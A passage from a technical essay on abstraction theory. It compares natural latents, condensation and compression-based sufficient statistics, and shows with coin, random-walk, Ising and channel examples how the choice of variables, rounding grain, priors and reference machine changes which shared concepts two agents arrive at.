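This comparison makes program length look better than it should, however, because it compares a total with an abstraction. The total information in the state, H(X₁,X₂), is 3k bits for all three splits and doesn't change at all. The abstraction that compression selects is much less stable than total program length. In the coin example, a change of machine could expand the sufficient statistic from a few dozen bits to 469,000, and a longer record would make the jump larger. Comparing like with like gives a different picture:

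| Change of description | Total information | Selected abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| Different reference machine | Changes by at most a constant | Can change without limit |
| Separate renaming of each given variable | No change | No change |
| Different split | No change | Can change without limit |

So the advantage of natural latents lies in what agents have to agree on. Once Alice and Bob share a split and the probabilities, they don't need a common language. Alice might record X₁ in decimal and Bob in encrypted binary, and their natural latents would still match, as long as each variable sorts the states into the same classes for both of them. With sufficient statistics, sharing the data and the probabilities isn't enough if Alice and Bob use different reference machines.

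A defender of natural latents can also deny that dependence on the split is a defect. The greatest common divisor of 12 and 18 is 6, while that of 12 and 35 is 1, but this doesn't make common divisors arbitrary. Similarly, A is what (A, B) and (A, C) have in common, and B is what (B, A) and (B, C) have in common, and Alice and Bob can accept both statements.

This is a good reply when the problem itself supplies the variables. Karakasis and Saad describe two neighboring mobile-phone base stations, each with several antennas. Each station receives strong signals from the users near it, and both receive faint signals from users near the boundary between their areas. If X₁ is everything one station receives and X₂ is everything the other receives, the boundary users are what the variables have in common. If X₁ instead contained the signals from half of each station's antennas and X₂ contained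 the rest, nearly every user would appear in both. The signals would be the same, but the new grouping would not help pick out the boundary users.

The reply is weaker when the theory is supposed to explain which concepts a mind will form about a world that isn't already divided into variables. There is then a definite answer to what two given things have in common, but the theory doesn't explain why a mind would ask about those two things.

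### The same tests applied to condensation

Condensation passes the renaming test for the same reason as natural latents. The conditioned score is a sum of entropies, and *A summary of condensation* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) restates Eisenstat's conditions for a perfect condensation in terms of which variables are functions of which others and which are independent. Renaming each variable's values separately and one-to-one changes neither the entropies nor these relationships.

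The algorithmic version of condensation, which replaces given variables with given strings and entropies with program lengths, is more sensitive than the probabilistic version to how the data are written. *Condensation and relevance* gives the example of flips of a biased coin. The coin's bias is a useful latent variable in the probabilistic version, even if each flip is a separate given variable. In the algorithmic version, recording a flip takes a whole symbol however biased the coin is, so knowing the bias doesn't shorten the description unless each given string contains several flips. Demski suggests fixing this by letting some symbols add more to the length than others, but hasn't worked out the details.

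Changing the split affects condensation much as it affects natural latents. The shared latent is A when the variables are (A, B) and (A, C), but B when they are (B, A) and (B, C). Each split has a perfect condensation, so the score doesn't determine which split is better. It ranks systems of latents for a given list of variables, and *Research directions in condensation* likewise states the objectivity theorem for two latent models of the same given variables.

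However, condensation can sometimes combine lists that would give different natural latents. If Alice and Bob pool their variables, the list becomes (A, B), (A, C) and (B, C), as in the earlier case of three people who each saw two of three coin tosses. This list has no natural latent in the strong sense, but it has a perfect condensation in which A, B and C are separate latents, each shared by two of the given variables. The condensation contains both Alice's and Bob's concepts, each labelled with the variables it concerns.

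Agents with different given variables can't always resolve their differences by pooling those variables. Suppose Alice's variables are the independent fair bits A and B, while Bob's are A and a bit that records whether A equals B. Each list consists of two independent bits, so each has a perfect condensation with no shared latents. The pooled list contains three bits, any two of which determine the third. Like the three bits considered earlier, this list can't be condensed even approximately.

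Condensation also handles empty variables better than strong natural latents do. Adding a third given variable that is always 0 to (A, B) and (A, C) provides no information, but A is then no longer a strong natural latent, because it would have to be recoverable from the constant alone. A still satisfies weak redundancy, and the perfect condensation still holds, with A not contributing to the new variable. A commenter on *Condensation* notes that a small formal problem remains. Eisenstat's definition of equivalence between lists of given variables requires the lists to have the same number of members, so adding a constant makes the list technically different.

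Even with a fixed list, condensation may leave some freedom in the choice of latents. *Research directions in condensation* considers a random walk in which the given variables are the walker's positions at successive times. One can divide the whole period at some point, keep dividing the parts until only single times remain, and use copies of the walker's positions at the dividing points as latents. Two people who choose different dividing points get latents that don't match one to one. Eisenstat expects instead that a few latents in either system will nearly determine each latent in the other. This would be weaker than a match between individual concepts, but far better than the complete mismatch that a change of split can produce.

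An experiment in *Elementary condensation* (2026) suggests that the choice of given variables also matters in practice. The author took candidate concepts from the internal activations of small language models and scored them with a version of the condensation score, treating each position in a text as a given variable. On 50,000 eight-word openings of children's stories, the most successful method found a concept shared by all eight positions: whether the text began with "once upon a time there was a". On random windows of 12 tokens (words or parts of words) from web text, every method scored within about 0.1 bits of storing each token separately.

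A random window of web text can start anywhere in a sentence, so its fifth token has no consistent role, whereas story openings line up by position. So the author doesn't conclude that web text lacks shared concepts. Grammatical units such as noun phrases might work better as given variables, but the author hasn't tested them.

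## How the grouping and grain of the variables change the answer

Even if everyone agrees that the data are 1,000 flips of one coin, two choices still affect whether the coin's bias counts as a natural latent. We have to choose a grouping, by treating either single flips or batches of flips as the variables, and a grain, by deciding how finely to distinguish values of the bias.

### Single flips or batches

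Wentworth and Lorell discuss grouping using 1,000 rolls of a die of unknown bias. The arithmetic is easier for 1,000 flips of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Let Λ be the bias rounded down to a multiple of 0.1. It has ten equally likely values, so its entropy is 3.32 bits. A single flip leaves 3.05 of those bits uncertain, so Λ badly fails strong redundancy when each flip is a separate variable. If the variables are instead the first 500 flips and the last 500, each half leaves only about 0.44 bits uncertain.

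Weak redundancy works without any grouping, since 999 flips leave only about 0.31 bits of uncertainty about Λ, but the resulting bound is much looser than with grouping. Suppose Bob's latent variable mediates exactly, and he then learns the flips one at a time. From each flip he can learn at most 0.31 bits about Λ, the uncertainty left by the other 999. Over 1,000 flips these limits add up to about 310 bits, which is useless as a bound because Λ has only 3.32 bits. With two batches of 500, the translation theorem gives a bound of 2 × 0.44 = 0.88 bits. Wentworth and Lorell note that the general bound grows with the number of variables and recommend grouping for this reason.

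*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* (2024) uses the stochastic version of the conditions to test both forms of redundancy on 24 noisy measurements of one normally distributed quantity, with noise half as large as the quantity's spread. The weak redundancy error is 0.03 bits and the strong one is 2.14 bits. Grouping the measurements into two sets of 12 would reduce the strong error to 0.49 bits, because 12 measurements estimate the quantity nearly as well as 24.

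Changing the grouping can also change which variable serves as the latent. Two single flips of the coin share only 0.08 bits of mutual information, so a constant is a natural latent over them with an error of 0.08 bits. The rounded bias has a larger error over two batches of 500 flips. Anyone who chose the grouping with the smallest error would therefore choose single flips and conclude that there was no shared structure to explain.

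The answer also depends on which flips are batched together. Suppose someone swaps the coin for another after flip 500, and the two biases are independent. The first 500 flips are then independent of the last 500, so the natural latent of those two batches is trivial. If the batches are instead the odd-numbered and even-numbered flips, each contains flips of both coins, and the approximate natural latent is the pair of biases. For a single coin, either grouping gives the same latent.

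### How finely to round the bias

A coin's exact bias has infinitely many digits. A thousand flips determine only the first one or two, and no finite number determines them all, so the exact bias has an infinite redundancy error under the deterministic condition. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* therefore applies both conditions to the bias only "to reasonable precision". Likewise, two chunks of gas determine the temperature only after it is rounded.

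To find a reasonable precision, we can take two batches of 1,000 flips and round the bias down to multiples of a fixed step. The table gives both errors in bits, computed with a normal approximation and averaged over all biases.

| Step | Entropy of Λ | Redundancy error from each batch | Mediation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a constant) | 0 | 0 | 3.88 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.04 | 2.93 |
| 0.1 | 3.32 | 0.31 | 0.96 |
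| 0.01 | 6.64 | 2.3 | 0.015 |
| 0.001 | 9.97 | 5.6 | less than 0.0001 |
| None (the exact bias) | infinite | infinite | 0 |

The redundancy errors follow from how well 1,000 flips locate the bias p. The remaining uncertainty is roughly normal, with standard deviation

σ = √(p(1 − p)/1,000)

σ is about 0.016 for a fair coin. If the step is much smaller than σ, the rounded bias has about log₂(4.13σ/step) bits of uncertainty, which averages to log₂(1/step) − 4.38 over all biases. Each additional decimal digit therefore adds 3.32 bits of error. With a step of 0.1, the observer is uncertain about the rounded bias only near one of the nine boundaries between steps. Each boundary adds about 2.6σ bits to the average, for a total of 0.31 bits.

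For the mediation error, there is an identity that holds whenever Λ has finite entropy:

I(X₁;X₂|Λ) = I(X₁;X₂) − H(Λ) + H(Λ|X₁) + H(Λ|X₂) − H(Λ|X₁,X₂)

With a step of 0.1, this is 3.88 − 3.32 + 0.31 + 0.31 − 0.22 = 0.96 bits. The batches share this information because each shows roughly where the bias lies within its step. With a step of 0.01 they usually don't, and the shared information falls to 0.015 bits. Most of that comes from biases within 0.02 of 0 or 1, where the flips are less noisy.

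No row has two small errors. About 16 equal steps would minimize the largest error, at a little over half a bit, while about 13 would minimize the sum of the three errors, at 1.53 bits. The conditions define the errors but don't set their relative importance. The more someone cared about redundancy relative to mediation, the fewer steps they would choose.

How finely Alice rounds affects what she can guarantee. Suppose Bob's latent variable mediates exactly. If Alice rounds to steps of 0.1, the theorem limits Bob's uncertainty about her latent to 0.62 of its 3.32 bits. Rounding to steps of 0.001 makes her latent more informative about the coin, but it raises the limit to 11.2 bits, which is more than her latent contains, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything.

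Even if Alice and Bob agree on the step size, their latents can differ. Suppose Alice rounds the bias down to a multiple of 0.1 and Bob rounds it to the nearest one. If Alice's value is 0.3, Bob's is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.4, so she has 1 bit of uncertainty about his latent. He has 0.9 bits of uncertainty about hers on average, because he can be certain of her value only when his is the lowest or highest possible. This is consistent with the theorem because both latents have substantial errors. The conditions also don't require equal steps of bias. Equal steps in the odds of heads would put the boundaries elsewhere, so relabeling the exact bias can change the latent that rounding produces, even if the relabeling loses no information.

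### Longer batches don't remove the choice

More data changes which grain works best, but it doesn't solve the problem. With 100,000 flips per batch and a step of 0.1, the redundancy error falls to 0.03 bits and the mediation error rises to about 3.9. The mediation error rises because the longer batches share more digits of the bias, and Λ keeps only the first. A step ten times finer would roughly restore the original balance. At least for latents made by rounding, the larger of the two errors can be reduced only to about half a bit, however long the batches are. That error does become a smaller share of the batches' mutual information, which grows by 1 bit each time their length quadruples.

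The stochastic version of redundancy doesn't require rounding, because it asks only how much a second batch would add to what the first reveals about the bias. A second batch of equal length halves the variance of an estimate, which is worth half a bit. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* points out that this remains true however many rolls or flips the first batch contains. The post also derives a rule that connects the errors for any distribution:

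I(Λ;X₂|X₁) + I(Λ;X₁|X₂) = [I(Λ;X₁,X₂) − I(X₁;X₂)] + I(X₁;X₂|Λ)

The left-hand side is the sum of the two stochastic redundancy errors. The bracket is the information Λ carries beyond what X₁ and X₂ share, and the last term is the mediation error. For the exact bias, the mediation error is zero and the bracket is 1 bit, so the redundancy error is half a bit for each batch.

For two normally distributed variables with correlation ρ, the post finds the whole trade-off. If the mediation error is m bits, let r = √(1 − 2⁻²ᵐ), which is the correlation that remains once Λ is known. The larger of the two redundancy errors is then at least

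½ log₂((1 + ρ)/(1 + r))

As ρ approaches 1, the smallest bound that all three errors can meet approaches 0.21 bits. If the variables become identical, this bound drops to zero, because either variable can serve as the latent. The formula covers all latents, including noisy ones, so no way of rounding can give a lower bound in the normal case.

If two variables have several things in common, the error an agent tolerates also determines how many of them the latent includes. *Introduction*, the opening post of the same series, previews this result for normally distributed variables with several matching components. The best latent reduces every strongly correlated component to the same remaining correlation and leaves out the weaker ones. If the components have correlations of 0.99, 0.9 and 0.5, an agent who allows less than 0.62 bits of mediation error needs a latent with all three. Between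 0.62 and 2.6 bits, the best latent drops the weakest component, and above 2.6 bits it keeps only the strongest. Two agents with the same variables and probabilities could therefore have concepts with different numbers of parts.

Rounding also prevents a subtler failure. The exact frequency of heads in all 2,000 flips is a poor substitute for the bias because it reveals the total number of heads. Given that total, the count in one batch determines the count in the other. The exact frequency therefore has a mediation error of about 5.1 bits, compared with 3.88 for a constant. The first digit or so of the frequency behaves like the bias, but the last digits create dependence that wasn't there before. Wentworth and Lorell describe the same effect for a die and trace the most subtle mistakes in using natural latents to these last digits.

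### Joining flips in the program-length version

Grouping matters even more in the program-length version of condensation. Demski noted in January 2026 that a latent for the bias doesn't shorten the code there unless each given string contains several flips. If the coin lands heads nine times in ten, the best code that uses whole bits takes 1 bit per flip for single flips, 0.645 for pairs and 0.533 for triples, and it approaches the entropy of 0.469 bits per flip as the strings get longer. In the probabilistic version, knowing the bias brings even a single flip down to 0.469 bits, so the flips don't need to be grouped.

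Demski proposes to fix this by giving symbols different lengths in bits, much as a handwritten 1 takes less ink than an 8. Each symbol gets a positive probability p and a length of log₂(1/p) bits. The probabilities must add up to 1, so shortening one symbol makes others longer. For the 90/10 coin, heads would have a length of 0.15 bits and tails 3.32, so the average length per flip would equal the entropy.

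This would remove the incentive to join flips, but someone would have to choose the code length for each outcome. The average record is shortest when those lengths match the coin's probabilities, so the repair brings probabilities into a theory that was supposed to use only strings and programs.

### Structure at every scale

In the coin example, the length of the batches at least suggests a range of sensible grains. Eisenstat's 2026 survey of open problems includes systems with no preferred scale, such as the random walk from the previous section, in which the walker steps left or right with equal probability at each moment.

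Suppose Alice and Bob divide the same walk of 1,024 steps. Alice cuts it in half at step 512 and keeps halving the pieces, while Bob first cuts at step 400 and makes different later cuts too. Neither set of cuts is more correct than the other. Both systems satisfy condensation's independence requirement exactly, because the walker's position at a cut contains everything about the past that matters for the future.

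The position at step 512 has an entropy of about 5.5 bits, and Bob's first latent leaves about 4.5 of them uncertain. If he uses more latents, only the nearest cut on each side of step 512 matters. With cuts 64 steps away on both sides, about 3.5 bits remain, and each fourfold reduction in the distance removes another bit. So two of Bob's latents are enough to locate Alice's approximately if his cuts are close enough together, which is the few-to-one match that Eisenstat expects.

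Whether the match counts as precise again depends on the grain. Cuts 64 steps away locate the walker to within about 6 positions, which is precise compared with the 23 or so positions the walker has typically moved by step 512, but imprecise compared with a single step.

The same thing happens with a single natural latent. Let X₁ be the path up to step 512 and X₂ the path from some later step onward. The position at step 512 mediates between them, but X₂ determines it only roughly. The uncertainty is about 4 positions if the gap is 16 steps and about 9 if it is 100. How coarsely to round the position therefore depends on the gap, and there is no natural choice of gap.

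A magnet near its critical temperature is a harder case. The Ising model represents a magnet as a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbors. At high temperatures, distant regions are almost independent, so their natural latent is trivial. At low temperatures, most of the tiny magnets point the same way, and any large region reveals this common direction, which is a natural latent of about 1 bit. Near the critical temperature, large domains contain smaller domains of the opposite direction, which contain smaller ones still. In the two-dimensional model at that temperature, the correlation between distant magnets falls by only about 16% each time the distance doubles, so it doesn't suddenly become negligible at any distance.

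Physicists study such systems by renormalization, which repeatedly replaces blocks of magnets with single summary variables. One scheme might use blocks two magnets wide, which produces summaries of regions 2, 4, 8 and 16 magnets wide. Another might use blocks three wide, which produces summaries of regions 3, 9 and 27 wide, so the two schemes never summarize regions of the same size. Eisenstat asks what the objectivity theorem implies about how two such schemes are related. The question is open, and it is a demanding test for condensation because physicists already use both kinds of summary successfully.

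### When a wide range of grains gives the same latent

The choice matters much less when a system has a clear gap between fast and slow changes. The random process that Wentworth and Lorell describe has such a gap, and its slow part is approximately a natural latent between the state now, X₁, and the state after a suitable delay, X₂.

For example, suppose the slow part is a fair bit that flips with a probability of one in a million at each step, and the fast part is one of 1,024 equally likely values, with a 10% chance at each step of being replaced by a fresh random value. The latent is the slow bit's initial value, which X₁ determines exactly. The table shows the latent's other errors, in bits, for different delays.

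| Delay in steps | Redundancy error from the later state | Mediation error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0002 | 2.56 |
| 50 | 0.0008 | 0.009 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | less than 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 0.08 | less than 0.0001 |
| 100,000 | 0.44 | less than 0.0001 |

After 10 steps, the fast part often still has its old value, which the slow bit doesn't account for. After 100,000 steps, the slow bit has had time to change. But for any delay between 50 and 10,000 steps, both errors are below 0.1 bits and the latent is the same, so Alice and Bob could choose delays that differ by a factor of 200 and still agree.

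A gap in the distribution of biases can also settle how finely to round the bias. Suppose the coin comes from the earlier bag of ten, with biases of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. Rounding in steps of 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001 now gives the same latent, which is the identity of the coin. This latent mediates exactly between two batches of 1,000 flips, and each batch determines it to within a hundredth of a bit. The flips are as noisy as before, and the only change is that biases between these ten values have zero probability.

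## Where the probabilities come from, and whether the reference machine returns

In the example of the bag of ten coins, the distribution of biases determined how finely to round. Such a distribution could come from observed frequencies, an agent's prior beliefs, or a universal prior that weights each hypothesis by the length of its program.

### Counting repeated cases

An observer can estimate the probabilities by recording the pair (X₁, X₂) many times and counting how often each combination occurs. The observer must choose which cases count as repetitions, and this choice can create or remove a natural latent, even though the frequencies are correct either way. Suppose a mint makes equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Let X₁ and X₂ be two batches of 100 flips of the same coin. If each case uses a new coin from the mint, the kind of coin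 is a natural latent of almost exactly 1 bit. If every case uses the same coin, the batches are independent and the natural latent is trivial.

Counting also fails when the variables have too many values. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent random strings of 30 bits and the observer records 1,000 pairs. Almost certainly no string occurs twice, so each recorded value of X₁ goes with exactly one value of X₂. Under the observed frequencies, the variables determine each other and have an exact natural latent of log₂ 1,000 (about 10) bits, even though they are actually independent. To avoid this, the observer has to make an assumption about the pairs that haven't occurred yet, which is in effect a prior.

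### Two ways of knowing nothing

An agent with no relevant knowledge must still use judgment to choose a prior. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the example of 1,000 draws, with replacement, from an urn of black and white balls in an unknown ratio. The agent could treat every number of black balls drawn as equally likely, or every sequence of colors. Only one sequence has no black balls, but about 10³⁰⁰ sequences have exactly 500, so the second prior makes a roughly even split almost certain.

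The two priors also lead to different natural latents. If we replace the draws with coin flips, the first prior is the uniform prior from the earlier examples. Under that prior, two batches of 1,000 flips have 3.88 bits of mutual information, and the coin's rounded bias explains most of it. Under the second prior, every flip is an independent fair toss, so the natural latent is trivial. An agent with the second prior can't learn from experience, and would still give the next flip an even chance of heads after seeing 900 heads in a row.

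### The universal prior

Solomonoff's universal prior covers every computable hypothesis about a stream of data. A hypothesis ν gets a weight of 2 to the power −K(ν), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. The prediction is a weighted mixture of all of them:

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x)

This prior would supply the probabilities for natural latents without any judgment about urns or coins, but K(ν) depends on the reference machine. Changing the machine can multiply a hypothesis's weight by up to 2ᶜ, where c is the constant from the invariance theorem. For c = 300 bits, this factor is about 10⁹⁰.

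*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* suggests using only "natural" machines, those with a short interpreter on some reference machine that everyone accepts. It concedes that there is no consensus on such a machine and that looking for the most natural one would be circular. But it argues that the exact choice has little practical effect. The best support for this is that enough data should outweigh the prior.

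### When data wash out the prior

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that agents with different but compatible priors will come to agree if they watch the same data indefinitely. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* states the compatibility condition as absolute continuity. Let P and Q be the two agents' probabilities. If every event with zero probability under P also has zero probability under Q, then their forecasts merge with probability 1 according to Q. Merging means that the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event shrinks to zero, even for events that involve the whole infinite future.

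*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) illustrates the theorem with two agents who have different beliefs about a coin's bias. Suppose Alice's prior is uniform, while Bob expects a bias of about 0.2 and is as confident as if he had already seen 100 flips. Before the first flip, Alice gives heads a probability of 0.5 and Bob gives it 0.2. After 100,000 flips with 70,000 heads, their probabilities of heads are 0.7000 and 0.6995.

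The agent who believes that all flips are independent and fair doesn't meet the condition. They are certain that the long-run share of heads will be exactly one half, and Alice's uniform prior gives that event zero probability. No amount of data will bring their probabilities for that event closer together. The condition can hardly be weakened, because *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for merging.

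The theorem also puts no limit on how long the forecasts take to converge, and its "probability 1" is the probability according to one of the agents. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) points out that on a Bayesian reading the result concerns only that agent's beliefs. The agent is certain that the forecasts will converge, but this does not guarantee that they will.

Natural latents have a further problem, because the data that wash out the prior can also leave almost no shared information for the latent to capture. After a million flips of one coin, Alice knows its bias so well that the next two batches of 1,000 flips share less than a millionth of a bit of information, compared with 3.88 bits at the start. She and Bob now agree, but only on a trivial natural latent. To agree on a useful one, they need new cases, such as a new coin from a mint whose earlier coins they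 have both watched being flipped. The appeal to data therefore needs a class of repeated cases too.

Solomonoff showed that if a computable process μ generates the data, the expected squared difference between the mixture's predictions and the true probabilities, summed over all time, is at most K(μ) · ln 2. The process must be computable so that it has some weight in the mixture. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* treats this bound as the main justification for using the method on long sequences of low complexity.

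Changing the machine adds at most c · ln 2 to the bound. For c = 10,000 bits, the low end of Bauwens and colleagues' rough estimate, this is about 6,900. Giving even odds on a bit that is certain produces a squared error of ½, so the extra error could equal that of nearly 14,000 such predictions. The bound doesn't limit when these errors occur.

Two universal priors on different machines satisfy the Blackwell–Dubins condition, since each gives every event at least 2⁻ᶜ times the probability that the other gives it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses similar reasoning to show that a Bayesian mixture merges with any true distribution it includes. So in the limit, the choice of machine stops affecting predictions.

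This applies to the exact mixture, which no computer can calculate. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study predictors whose KL divergence from the mixture is at most η bits. They prove that, for infinitely many computable environments μ, the approximation can increase total error by order η · 2^K(μ). For example, suppose an opening sequence is certain in μ but has a probability of 2⁻³⁰ under the mixture, and a predictor replaces the mixture's next million predictions after it with even odds. In μ, the predictor is then certain to make a million uninformative predictions. Yet its total divergence from the mixture is less than 0.001 bits, because each replacement adds at most 1 bit, weighted by the 2⁻³⁰ probability of the opening.

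The extra error, averaged over environments by their prior weights, is only of order η. An approximate predictor can therefore do very well overall and still fail badly in environments with low prior weight, and the reference machine determines which environments those are.

### Two agents 50 bits apart

At any finite time, then, Alice and Bob should expect to agree only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem, however, assumes identical predictions, and their earlier *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (June 2024) shows that this assumption is hard to relax.

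In their example, X₁ is a string of a million random bits sent into a communication channel, and X₂ is the string that comes out. Either the channel is broken and X₂ is unrelated noise, or it works and X₂ is a perfect copy of X₁. Alice is nearly certain that the channel is broken and Bob is nearly certain that it works, but each gives the possibility they doubt a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰.

For Alice, a constant is a natural latent, with a mediation error of about a million times 2⁻⁵⁰, or less than a billionth of a bit. For Bob, X₁ is a natural latent, with a redundancy error of the same size. Their latents differ by a million bits, even though the KL divergence between their predictive distributions is only about 50 bits in either direction, because that much evidence would convert either of them to the other's view. With longer strings and smaller probabilities, the difference between the latents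 can grow exponentially with the divergence, so no reasonable bound on the KL divergence guarantees that two agents' natural latents match.

A commenter asks whether this is a failure, since a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can change how neuroscientists think about the brain, and their concepts ought to change with it. This seems right for the channel, where Alice and Bob hold opposite views at odds of about 10¹⁵ to 1. But the example undermines the appeal to universal priors, because two such priors can initially differ by about c bits, and c is probably well above 50.

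A stricter measure of agreement does give a guarantee. If Alice's and Bob's probabilities for any event differ by at most δ, a standard inequality implies that their values for the conditional entropy of a k-bit variable differ by at most about δk + h(δ) bits. For million-bit strings and a δ of one in ten million, each error in the translation theorem changes by at most a few tenths of a bit. By the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, the agents eventually reach this kind of agreement, but for long strings this may take a very long time.

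Another latent would suit both agents in the example. Let Λ be the common string if X₁ and X₂ match, and a blank if they don't. Λ is almost always blank under Alice's probabilities and almost always equals X₁ under Bob's, and its errors are far below a billionth of a bit for both. The two conditions give neither agent a reason to choose Λ, because a simpler latent already satisfies them.

One remedy in the 2024 post is to require a latent of this more robust kind, which the post builds by resampling each string from its distribution given the other. Alice and Bob would still disagree about which values of the resampled latent are likely, but they would agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the strings. A bound added that July covers other distributions, though it gets worse as the number of variables grows. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* proves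 that if a latent stays natural when the weights of several mixed distributions change, it is natural over each of those distributions.

None of this proves a translation theorem for agents who almost agree. When the 2025 version of the theorem came out, a reader hoped that an agent with far more computing power than Bob, but only slightly better predictions in some domain, would have to share Bob's concepts there. Wentworth and Lorell replied that their theorems are not always robust to approximate agreement. They pointed to one possible workaround, a version of natural latents that uses program lengths instead of probabilities.

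### Natural latents from program lengths

Wentworth and Lorell introduce this version with a customer in a foreign bar who points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for one of those. The bartender brings another drink of the same kind. They have the same category in mind, though they haven't exchanged nearly enough examples to define it. Both are ideal compressors, who look for the shortest descriptions of what they see.

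Each drink is now a string xᵢ instead of a random variable. A fixed machine T prints xᵢ from two inputs, a shared string Λ and an individual string φᵢ. Mediation requires the combined length of Λ and all the φᵢ to be within ε bits of the shortest such description of all the strings. Redundancy requires that, for every i, the combined length of a shared string Λ′ and an individual string φ′ᵢ be within ε′ bits of the shortest description of xᵢ alone.

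Suppose three strings each consist of the same 1,000 random bits followed by 1,000 random bits of their own. The table gives description lengths in bits, ignoring small overheads.

| Shared string | Length for all three strings | Length for one string |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest possible | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Nothing | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| All the data | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| The common 1,000 bits | 4,000 | 2,000 |

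An empty shared string satisfies redundancy but fails mediation because 2,000 bits are repeated. If the shared string contains all the data, it satisfies mediation but fails redundancy, since a description of one string then includes 2,000 irrelevant bits. Only the common part meets both conditions.

The theorem has the same form as before. If Λ satisfies mediation and Λ′ satisfies redundancy, then

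K(Λ′|Λ) ≤ O(ε + ε′ + log K(x))

Here K(Λ′|Λ) is the length of the shortest program that prints Λ′ when given Λ, K(x) is the complexity of all the strings together, and O(…) means "at most a fixed multiple of". So if the customer and the bartender each find a string that satisfies both conditions, a short program can turn either string into the other.

The proof replaces entropies with complexities in the earlier argument. A string almost determines any near-shortest program for it, because the program and the string together have about the same complexity as either alone. Each xᵢ therefore nearly determines Λ′. Mediation implies that the strings share almost no information once Λ is known, and the rest of the argument is unchanged. The logarithm appears because the rule for splitting a joint complexity into parts holds only up to logarithmic terms.

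The logarithm makes this version useless for small latents, even when everyone uses the same machine. For data with a complexity of a million bits, log₂ K(x) is about 20 bits. A coin's bias rounded to three decimal places takes only 10 bits, so the theorem can't guarantee that two agents share it. In the probabilistic version, by contrast, the bound was about 0.12 bits for Carol's median, which had an entropy of 1 bit.

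In exchange, the program-length version avoids the problem of tiny mixtures. The customer and the bartender compress strings that actually exist, so the result doesn't depend on how probable each of them thought those strings were. In the channel example, anyone who sees the two strings can tell whether they match. A reader objected that this hardly avoids the problem, since both agents now have to observe the same data. The program-length version does replace one strong assumption with another, but agents can more easily check whether they have seen the same strings than whether they have the same probabilities.

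The bar example still takes its variables as given, because Wentworth and Lorell assume that both people have already divided the scene into individual drinks, which they call their most serious simplification. To handle several kinds of drink, they look for a way to group the drinks so that each group has its own natural latent and the groups share no information. If such a grouping exists, it is unique, because two strings have to be in the same group exactly when they share information. Real drinks of every kind have a lot in common, such as being liquids in containers, so the machine has to contain this background knowledge already, and both people should use only knowledge that they expect the other to have.

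A reviewer complained that the original account included no rigorous example of such a latent and no proof that one exists. The reviewer tentatively suggested a construction in which Λ is a complicated program that always halts and each xᵢ is its output on a long random input. This construction works for the three strings in the table, which are of this type, but not for every program. If the program flips the bits of its input wherever a fixed secret string has a 1, the outputs are independent random strings that contain no information about the secret, so redundancy fails. The construction also requires that each output nearly determine the program.

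### What a different machine costs

So far, the customer and the bartender have used the same reference machine. To allow for different machines, Wentworth and Lorell increase the errors ε and ε′ by the number of bits needed to simulate one machine on the other, so the bound includes the invariance constant. The table shows how much of a latent could be lost when it is translated, for two values of this constant, if we ignore the logarithm and take the fixed multiple to be 1.

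| Size of the latent | Simulation cost of 300 bits | Simulation cost of 50,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits (a rounded bias) | All of it | All of it |
| 1,000 bits (a two-line recipe) | 30% | All of it |
| 1,000,000 bits | 0.03% | 5% |

A rigged machine like Müller's can make the latent disappear. Suppose two strings share a passage s of a million random bits and are otherwise unrelated. On an ordinary machine, s is their natural latent. On a machine with s built in, printing s takes a single bit, so relative to that machine the strings share almost no information and an empty latent is enough. Building in s has the same effect as background knowledge, as when someone who knows a recipe by heart learns nothing from seeing it in two cookbooks.

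But the difference between the machines limits how much their natural latents can differ. If simulating one machine on the other takes 50 bits, the latents can differ by only some multiple of 50 bits, plus the logarithmic term. In the probabilistic version, a divergence of 50 bits between Alice and Bob could come with a difference of a million bits.

### Condensation with strings

Condensation also has a string version, in which the machine has a more prominent role. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* describes a simple variant in which one top program has access to a list of other strings and must print every observation, each labelled with its location. To score a set of observations, one deletes as many strings as possible while the program still prints that set correctly, then adds up the lengths of what is left.

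The post's example is a picture of two red squares on a black background. A good model has a top program, a string for the concept of a red square and a string for each particular square. Printing one red pixel takes the top program and two of the strings, which scores poorly because a pixel holds so little information. Printing a whole square takes the same program and strings but is close to optimal, and so is printing the whole picture.

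The scoring rules have to prevent a modeler from hiding information in the list. For example, a modeler could make some strings one bit longer than the others so that the positions of the longer strings encode a message. The post therefore counts the lengths of the strings as part of the top program's complexity.

This variant can't handle single flips of a biased coin, for the reason given in the previous section. The proposed repair, which the post attributes to Eisenstat, has the top string generate a probability distribution over the other strings, so that likely strings count for less than a bit. Unlike the code lengths in Demski's repair, these probabilities are part of the model, so specifying them makes the top string longer.

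In a fuller version, each model includes its own Turing machine, along with the latent strings and a record of which observations each string contributes to. Given all the latents, the machine must print all the observations. If it receives only some of the latents, together with everything above them, it must print every observation whose latents are all present. The reconstruction and Markov conditions are the same as for almost perfect condensations, with program lengths in place of entropies.

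A worked proof covers two small arrangements of latents. In both, each latent in one model is nearly determined by the corresponding latent in the other model and those above it, with an error of a small multiple of ε plus logarithmic terms. Eisenstat expects a one-to-one match in general, but this may need an extra condition, such as every latent being necessary.

Giving each model its own machine doesn't remove the dependence on a reference machine. The proof reconstructs observations by running the model's machine, so the error includes the length of that machine's description. If a modeler built a million-bit passage into the machine instead of giving it its own latent, the models' accounts of what the observations share could differ by a million bits.

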